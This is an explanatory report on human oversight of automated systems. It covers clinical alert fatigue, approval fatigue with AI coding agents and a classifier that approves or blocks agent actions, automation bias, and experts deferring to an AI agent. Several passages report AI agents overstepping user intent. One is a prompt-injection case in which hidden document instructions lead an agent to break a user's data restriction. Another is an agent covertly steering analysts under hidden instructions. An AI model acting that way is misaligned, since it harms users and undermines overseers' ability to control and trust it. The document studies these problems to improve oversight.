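Doctors override most alerts, going ahead despite the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of alerts about drugs that interact. It reports a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

A careful doctor could produce these rates, so they don't prove alert fatigue. Suppose a doctor judges alerts as well as the strict reviewer judged AI outputs, accepting 80% of true alerts and 10% of false ones. This doctor would override about 91 of the 108 alerts, or 84%, and about 89 of those overrides would be correct.

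Researchers have compared real overrides with guidelines and patients' charts to check whether they were justified. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100% across studies. Doctors often explained their overrides by saying that the patient had tolerated the drug before, or that they would monitor the patient. Some alerts misfire. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a patient's home medications on admission to hospital. It also appeared when outpatient clinicians opened the record, and it was sensible for them to dismiss it.

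The override rate can even be lowest where overriding does the most harm. In a study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts, and 92% of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, but only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. A hospital that looked only at override rates would try to fix the allergy alerts first.

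Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that explicitly measured alert fatigue, which it did by counting alerts. They propose looking instead for a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. They also argue that similar override rates for every type of alert would suggest fatigue. If the rates differ, clinicians may be reading the alerts but misjudging some of the risks, and explaining those risks more clearly may help more than removing alerts.

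Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians may have had too many uninformative alerts to sort through, or the alerts may have lost their effect as clinicians got used to them. The records included about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccination, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so a further drop in that rate would have been hard to detect.

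Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit (for example, 14% instead of 20%). Acceptance was also 10% lower when there was a five-percentage-point higher share of repeated reminders for the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

The records gave little evidence that reminders lose their effect over time. Of six new reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. However, in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

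The result for repeated reminders doesn't show that repetition causes overrides. A clinician who ignores a vaccination reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit, so clinicians who accept few reminders could see more repeats even if repetition had no effect on them. Ancker and colleagues also didn't check which overrides were appropriate, so some of the lower acceptance may have reflected good judgement.

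Patients might not benefit even if clinicians accepted more alerts. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes. Another systematic review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, describes the effect of drug-interaction software on patient outcomes as unproven.

### The Anthropic experiment

People who supervise AI agents may face hundreds of approval requests a day. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a separate AI model decides whether to allow or block potentially risky actions. In August 2026, the company made this "auto mode" the default on several of its plans.

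Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

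The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed, so adding the testers would have raised the classifier's catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed about the same.

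Anthropic also found that, in ordinary use, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

### What the experiment can support

Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its own product, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. A small bias in the design couldn't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. But the testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own files are at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Their catch rate may therefore be lower than that of people doing their own work.

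Fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the misses. Even when the dangerous command came early, testers approved it about 83% of the time. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood the command. Shorter sessions wouldn't solve either problem.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks more like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others from the start. For example, people who approve everything unread may get through more prompts. Testers who had seen more prompts had probably also been working longer, so the vigilance decrement could explain some of the fall.

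The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Plans also differ from commands in that people reject them for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design. The 39% rejection rate still suggests that users are willing to say no when they have something substantial to judge.

The experiment may also flatter the classifier, because the commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous prompts also found that automated permission systems missed some of the cases they should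 have caught, according to Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

Anthropic adds evidence from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, so people who choose auto mode may do different work. Flagged sessions also may not be typical.

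The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

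The experiment is good evidence that approving commands one at a time gives ordinary users weak protection, but it provides much less evidence about an engineer who is changing a live system and reads every command carefully.

### Asking less often

Reducing the number of approval prompts can make oversight safer if people examine the remaining ones more carefully. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 4 of them dangerous, and 3 of those 4 are among the 20 that look riskiest. If a reviewer sees all 200 and catches 20% of the dangerous ones, they stop 0.8 on average. If they see only the 20 that look riskiest and catch 60% of the 3 dangerous ones, they stop 1.8 on average, even though they never see the fourth. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument with a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer, but the model contains no data on how quickly real reviewers tire.

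Removing irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate without making people more careful, so the rate can make this remedy look better than it is. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. That could have happened even if the pharmacists treated the remaining alerts as before. If they override 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. The change would still have saved them time.

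Yan tested ways to reduce approval prompts by having 113 people with no professional software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For another group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. The remaining participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

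| | Decided on every action | AI model screened actions | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Neither way of reducing prompts increased the share of unrequested actions that people blocked. Participants who wrote rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some may have welcomed the extra help. For example, almost everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

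The sessions were probably too short for much fatigue to develop, since participants spent only about two minutes on rules and decisions. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison with that group wasn't fully randomised. Fewer prompts might still help over a long working day, but the results show that they don't necessarily make people examine each prompt more carefully.

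A tool could also reduce prompts by learning from a person's past approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so the tool could end up permanently allowing actions that the person approved only because they were tired.

If designers don't reduce the number of approval prompts, users may avoid them by turning on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

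### Sorting by stakes

An organisation can reserve interruptions for the most serious risks. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. The hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that triggered warnings, and 1.0% of those that triggered reminders.

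The labels alone may not have caused these differences, because the more serious alerts may also have been more accurate or harder to bypass. Reminders achieved the least, making up 42% of all alerts but only 1.3% of the stopped prescriptions. Removing them would have spared doctors 52,146 alerts, but 517 prescriptions that were stopped would have gone through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those 517 were.

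Other evidence for sorting is weaker. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed several alternatives to ordinary pop-ups, including sorting by risk and requiring a reason for each override. Only tailoring alerts to the different roles of pharmacists and prescribers appeared to make prescribers accept more of them. Timing may matter too. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that clinicians quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose.

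Anthropic's auto mode also sorts actions by stakes. It lets Claude Code read files and edit those within the project, since users can review the edits later, and sends riskier actions to the classifier. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. But if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 83% of them, only about 1 in 6 of its blocks will be correct. These false alarms do less damage than false alerts in a hospital, because the agent usually tries another approach without interrupting anyone. Sometimes it asks the user instead, and Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

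### Reviewing plans and consequences

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and the person can judge whether the agent has understood the task. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage with them, although it doesn't show that they spot the dangerous ones.

An agent that starts with an acceptable plan can still go on to break the user's restrictions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in one document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an acceptable recipient, but sending the file would break the user's restriction. To notice this, the user has to know where the file's contents came from.

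Hossain and colleagues tested how much more detailed approval prompts help people reject unsafe requests. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Another group saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. When the display also linked the relevant steps and showed their combined consequence, people approved 24.2%.

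With the fullest display, people became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, not just more suspicious. They approved 86% of safe requests, only slightly below the 92% approved with the ordinary prompt. In the pooled decisions, d', which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, was about 1.8 with the fullest display and 1.3 with the ordinary prompt. Most of the benefit came from giving people more information. Organising it by consequence may have helped further, but that gain could have been due to chance.

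The typical decision took 33 seconds with the fullest display and 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt. Few people would spend that long on each of several hundred requests a day, so this kind of review is practical only if the agent asks less often. Unsafe requests would also be far rarer in ordinary use than in the experiment, and reviewers would probably miss a larger share of them.

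## Automation bias: accepting what the system says

Automation bias means following an automated suggestion, or failing to act without one, despite available evidence to the contrary. Unlike the programmer with approval fatigue, who clicked "yes" without reading the command, an overseer with automation bias can read the material, have the evidence they need, and still accept a wrong answer because it came from the system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in medicine.

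Following a wrong suggestion is an error of commission. The radiologist commits one if the haemorrhage tool marks a visible scanner artefact as a bleed and she reports a bleed. Failing to act when the system gives no prompt is an error of omission, as when the tool marks nothing and she reports a clear scan although a bleed is visible. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in a flight simulation (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). People with a reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid, because they missed events that the aid failed to announce. They also followed wrong instructions from the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it.

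Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. A complacent radiologist glances at the scan for two seconds, while one with automation bias may study it for a minute and still accept the system's reading over what she sees. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the two problems overlap because attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. But Parasuraman and Manzey also describe people who called up all the information they needed to see that an aid was wrong and followed it anyway. An overseer may therefore have automation bias even if a log confirms that she opened every file.

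Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in novices and experts. Practice alone did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

### When relying on the system is justified

An overseer who nearly always agrees with a system isn't necessarily biased. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) discusses RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures alone don't show automation bias, because 18% could still be well above the rate for other prisoners, and most of the agreement could be about prisoners whom the program correctly rates as low risk. Showing bias would require cases in which the officials had evidence that the program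 was wrong.

A simple calculation shows when an overseer should give way. Suppose the question has two possible answers, the system is right with probability a, the overseer's own judgement is right with probability h, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

P(system is right, given a disagreement) = a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

| System's accuracy | Overseer's accuracy | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
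|---|---|---|
| 96% | 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 80% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 27% |

These are averages, so a radiologist who sees an unmistakable bleed should report it however accurate the tool usually is. In a doubtful case, she should side with whichever is usually more accurate, herself or the tool, so she needs to know how accurate the tool is. If she believes it is right 96% of the time and its accuracy has dropped to 60%, she will give up correct answers even though her reasoning is sound.

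### Clinicians given wrong answers

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how wrong AI predictions affected the diagnoses of 457 US clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients without help. For six others, they saw an AI model's predictions, three of which came from a version the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to give patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia.

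Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. If those effects held in a hospital, a tool that gave such biased predictions for more than about one patient in five would make diagnosis less accurate overall.

People may be more likely to accept a system's errors after a run of correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists, who did better than the rest, rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 45.5% when it was wrong.

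Real systems can also get worse while people are using them. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that imitated this. The paper describes the 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

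Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. When the system was at its best, they did worse than it would have done alone, so they must have rejected some correct recommendations. After the system deteriorated, they did better than it did, but worse than participants did before they saw its recommendations. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed.

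Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the recommendation. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline significantly over the session, but participants' confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

This is less foolish than it sounds. The formula above implies that a participant who is right 80% of the time and believes the 96% figure should defer to the system in most single disagreements. But the number of disagreements should have changed their mind. They would expect to disagree with the system on about two recordings in ten, but would disagree on about eight in ten if it were always wrong. People who treat each case separately can miss a pattern that a running count would reveal.

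The trial can't show how doctors would cope with a subtler fault. The system's accuracy always fell in the same order, and nobody can separate the effect of the wrong recommendations from that of the mismatched pictures in the last block. Participants had only a recording and a few facts about each patient, whereas a doctor at the bedside would know more but have more noise and less time.

### When outcomes fail to correct the overseer

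*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn that an AI is wrong when patients don't respond as it predicted. In two experiments with 223 physicians, they mostly didn't.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

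The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points.

The labels influenced who got the drug, which helped make the labels look correct. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with only 48% of the others, because more of the others went without the drug. A physician who compared the two groups' recoveries would therefore think the AI had been right. The average physician also left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had little evidence of how such patients did without the drug.

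In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians again failed to realise this. Because the disease was invented, they had no medical knowledge of it to use, so real doctors with real patients may do better. But the same thing can happen with a real disease. If a hospital gives less treatment to patients whom an AI expects to do badly, their poor results will seem to confirm the prediction. Testing whether the labels predict outcomes requires comparing patients who had different labels but the same treatment.

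### Deference when there is no right answer

Unlike the tasks in those experiments, many professional decisions have no correct answer. These include which data to use, how to measure success, and how to weigh ambiguous evidence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) examined whether experts make such choices themselves when they work with an AI agent.

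In a study covered by 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 50 professional analysts evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had about an hour with Claude Code to estimate how much the programme raised productivity and recommend either extending it to all farms or discontinuing it. According to the news report, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4% before it would extend the programme.

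Four decisions came up along the way, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost
- compare farms by adjusting for their differences, or by comparing their changes over time
- assess the effect on all member farms, or only on those enrolled
- count every farm equally, or weight farms by production

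For every decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Its instructions were to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Since a coin had picked the option, they would have matched it 50% of the time if the agent had had no influence. The researchers also estimated how much the agent's lean changed what people did:

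| Effect of the agent's lean | Percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

The effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant, but with only 50 analysts, the direct effect could be zero or large. The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because the four earlier choices affect the productivity estimate, which largely determines whether the programme passes the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

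KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. So most of the analysts weren't abandoning firm views, but when they did have a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

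### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. People don't notice every influence on them, with or without AI. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The altered prices swayed both groups' valuations equally, but the students admitted it while the estate agents largely denied it.

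But the low number of mentions doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware. Someone persuaded by a colleague's argument may later repeat it without naming the colleague. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, a manager reading the explanations would not have known how much of the analysis followed the agent's preferences.

Several features of the study may have made the agent's influence stronger than usual. Hidden instructions told the agent to take sides, and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. None of this could easily produce 86% agreement with a coin flip, but analysts working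 in their own field might resist its influence more.

Anthropic's commercial interest is less of a concern here than in its comparison of human and automated approvals, since this result doesn't favour its product. Other findings in the study are more favourable to the company. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The people who worked without AI were less experienced, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the agent. Still, an organisation that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence might get worse analyses.

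### Why this differs from missing an error

Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the usual idea of overreliance, accepting a wrong AI recommendation, assumes there is a right answer. If both options are defensible, an analyst who accepts the agent's choice has not missed an error. There is then no catch rate or d' to calculate, and a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will find nothing to correct.

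Following the agent may do no harm in a single analysis, but it becomes a problem when many people use the same model. In a check reported by KIberblick, an agent without hidden instructions picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so agents favor some options even when nobody has instructed them to.

Suppose ten teams each choose between two equally defensible options. If they choose independently and at random, the chance that at least eight agree is 11%. If each team instead has an 86% chance of following the same agent's preference, the chance that at least eight choose the agent's option is about 85%. A decision-maker who sees eight or more teams agree will probably think the question is settled, even though the options are still equally defensible and the agreement comes mostly from the agent the teams share.

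An expert's signature on a recommendation loses some of its value for the same reason. Organisations ask for it partly as evidence that a second person has considered the recommendation independently. If the expert took the assumptions from the agent, the signature still shows that someone is accountable, but it adds little evidence that the assumptions are good.

To measure this kind of deference, researchers have to vary which option the agent favours, as the coin flip did, and see whether people's choices change with it. Planting errors in the work can't measure it. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. Turner recommends written instructions that make the agent identify each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Both ideas are plausible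 and easy to try, but the study didn't test either.

### Rejecting good advice

An overseer who resists every suggestion avoids automation bias but loses the benefit of the system. The participants in the heart-sound trial gave up about nine percentage points of accuracy this way while the AI was working well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports of clinicians accepting wrong recommendations in 10 of them. It also found reports of clinicians distrusting AI or dismissing its alerts. In some cases, trust collapsed after the AI made errors, even though its performance was still within the expected range.

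In a 2015 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they saw it do better than a human forecaster. They named the paper "Algorithm Aversion" after this reaction. Training that shows overseers the system's errors is therefore risky, because it may put them off using the system instead of teaching them where it fails.

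It is hard to say whether overseers more often accept bad answers or reject good ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers about 15 complex cases, then saw experts' answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from approval to disapproval and 2.59% the other way, which suggests they had been too accepting about three times as often as too critical. But if most of the original ratings were approvals, there were more approvals to withdraw, so an approval may not have been three times as likely to be revised as a disapproval.

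Knowing that something comes from an AI can also change how people treat it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI. Yet inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse with either label, so the radiologists' lower ratings of AI advice gave little protection. Goulas and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 that experts intervene differently when work is labelled as AI-made. A test that hides the work's source may therefore misjudge how overseers will behave when they know it.

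The same overseer can make both failures on the same day, as in the heart-sound trial. Overseers therefore need to get better at telling which suggestions are wrong, because making them more or less trusting in general can't fix both.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most popular remedy is to make overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should stop the AI's answer from acting as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little. It also forces overseers to look at the evidence.

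Several experiments support having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge defendants in three mock criminal cases, the last of which came with a wrong assessment from a supposed AI. People were less accurate when they saw that assessment before giving their own verdict, and a second experiment found the same. Agudo and colleagues also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, in which people who judged first followed wrong AI advice less often, though they still followed some of it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

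Dong Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested trainee teachers on 12 classroom decisions, half of them with misleading AI recommendations. When the advice was misleading, trainees who made their own judgment before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason. For example, if 40% would otherwise have got both right, judging first would raise that to about 56%. When the advice was correct, trainees who judged first did slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance.

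In the heart-sound trial, however, judging first didn't help. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This probably shouldn't count as evidence that judging first does harm, because the difference in that block, taken alone, has a p-value of about 0.09, and the researchers had predicted the opposite.

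The results may conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. In the mock trials, people who judged first gave their verdict before seeing the AI's assessment of that case, so the assessment could not have affected it. The heart-sound trial measured people's final answers after they saw the recommendation, and participants often gave up a correct initial judgement.

They also had more reason to give up their first judgment. The researchers had told them that the system was 96% accurate, while Agudo and colleagues gave no accuracy figure, and a faint murmur is harder to recheck than written testimony. Judging first gives overseers an opinion of their own but doesn't help them decide whether to keep it.

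A hospital could store each radiologist's initial reading and compare it with the tool's. If the two differ, a colleague could look at the scan before anyone settles on an answer. A rise in disagreements over a week would also be a sign that the tool might have changed, even if no single radiologist noticed.

Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. If judging first raised accuracy from 40% to 56% when the advice was wrong and lowered it from 80% to 77% when the advice was right, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 16% of the advice were wrong. Half of the recommendations in Dong Yan's main comparison were misleading, far more than most organisations would tolerate. With a system whose error rate is below the 16% threshold, judging first is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents are unusually harmful.

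### Warnings, explanations and confidence scores

Warning people about an AI's errors takes little effort and can reduce automation bias. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to judge whether images of tissue contained more dark or light cells, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Telling participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them less likely to follow its errors than telling them it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing.

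A general warning about errors and bias also led people to pick up less of the AI's bias, which they otherwise carried into later decisions made without the AI. But in a third experiment, where the task was easy enough to do without help, warned participants who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions don't prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means "eliminate". People who are warned learn that some answers are wrong, but not which ones. The warning may make them more willing to object, and if that is its only effect, they will also reject more correct answers. The wording may not matter in every case. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer recommendations after learning how accurate the AI was, whether the figure described its successes or its errors.

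In two experiments, showing clinicians an explanation of the AI's prediction did not clearly improve their accuracy, even though an explanation could let them check the reasoning and find the flaw. In Jabbour's experiment, some clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points with the heat maps and 11.3 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions and to 88.5% with heat maps added, but the further gain was not significant.

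Other results are more favourable to explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, which studied how laypeople understand radiology reports, found that explanations for wrong predictions sometimes moved people from a wrong answer to the right one. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped people make better decisions, but all the AI advice was correct, so explanations that only made people more likely to follow it would also have improved their decisions.

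Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred to a language model especially strongly when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. A heat map of the inputs that influenced a model, or a fluent paragraph of reasons to agree, doesn't necessarily let the overseer test the answer. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the display that linked an agent's earlier steps to their combined consequence did help people tell unsafe requests from safe ones. It gave them facts they could compare with the user's instructions. Designers should probably judge an explanation by whether it makes a wrong answer easier to recognise, and test it on wrong answers.

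Case-specific reliability information, such as a confidence score for each scan, addresses the problem most directly. Suppose a tool is confident on four-fifths of scans and is right on 98% of those and 58% of the rest, or 90% overall. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time on both groups could follow the tool on the confident scans and her own judgement on the others, and together they would be right 94% of the time. But scans that are hard for the tool may also be hard for her. If she were right on only 60% of those scans, the combined figure would be about 90%, barely better than the tool alone.

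In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability in each case, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers argue that people also need to know something the AI doesn't.

The confidence scores also have to be accurate. If a scanner's settings change and the tool starts to misread images, it may still report high confidence, much as the heart-sound system's advertised figure stayed at 96% while its accuracy fell to zero. A hospital therefore has to keep comparing the scores with confirmed diagnoses, including when the tool was confident and the radiologist agreed.

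## Expertise: what the overseer has to know

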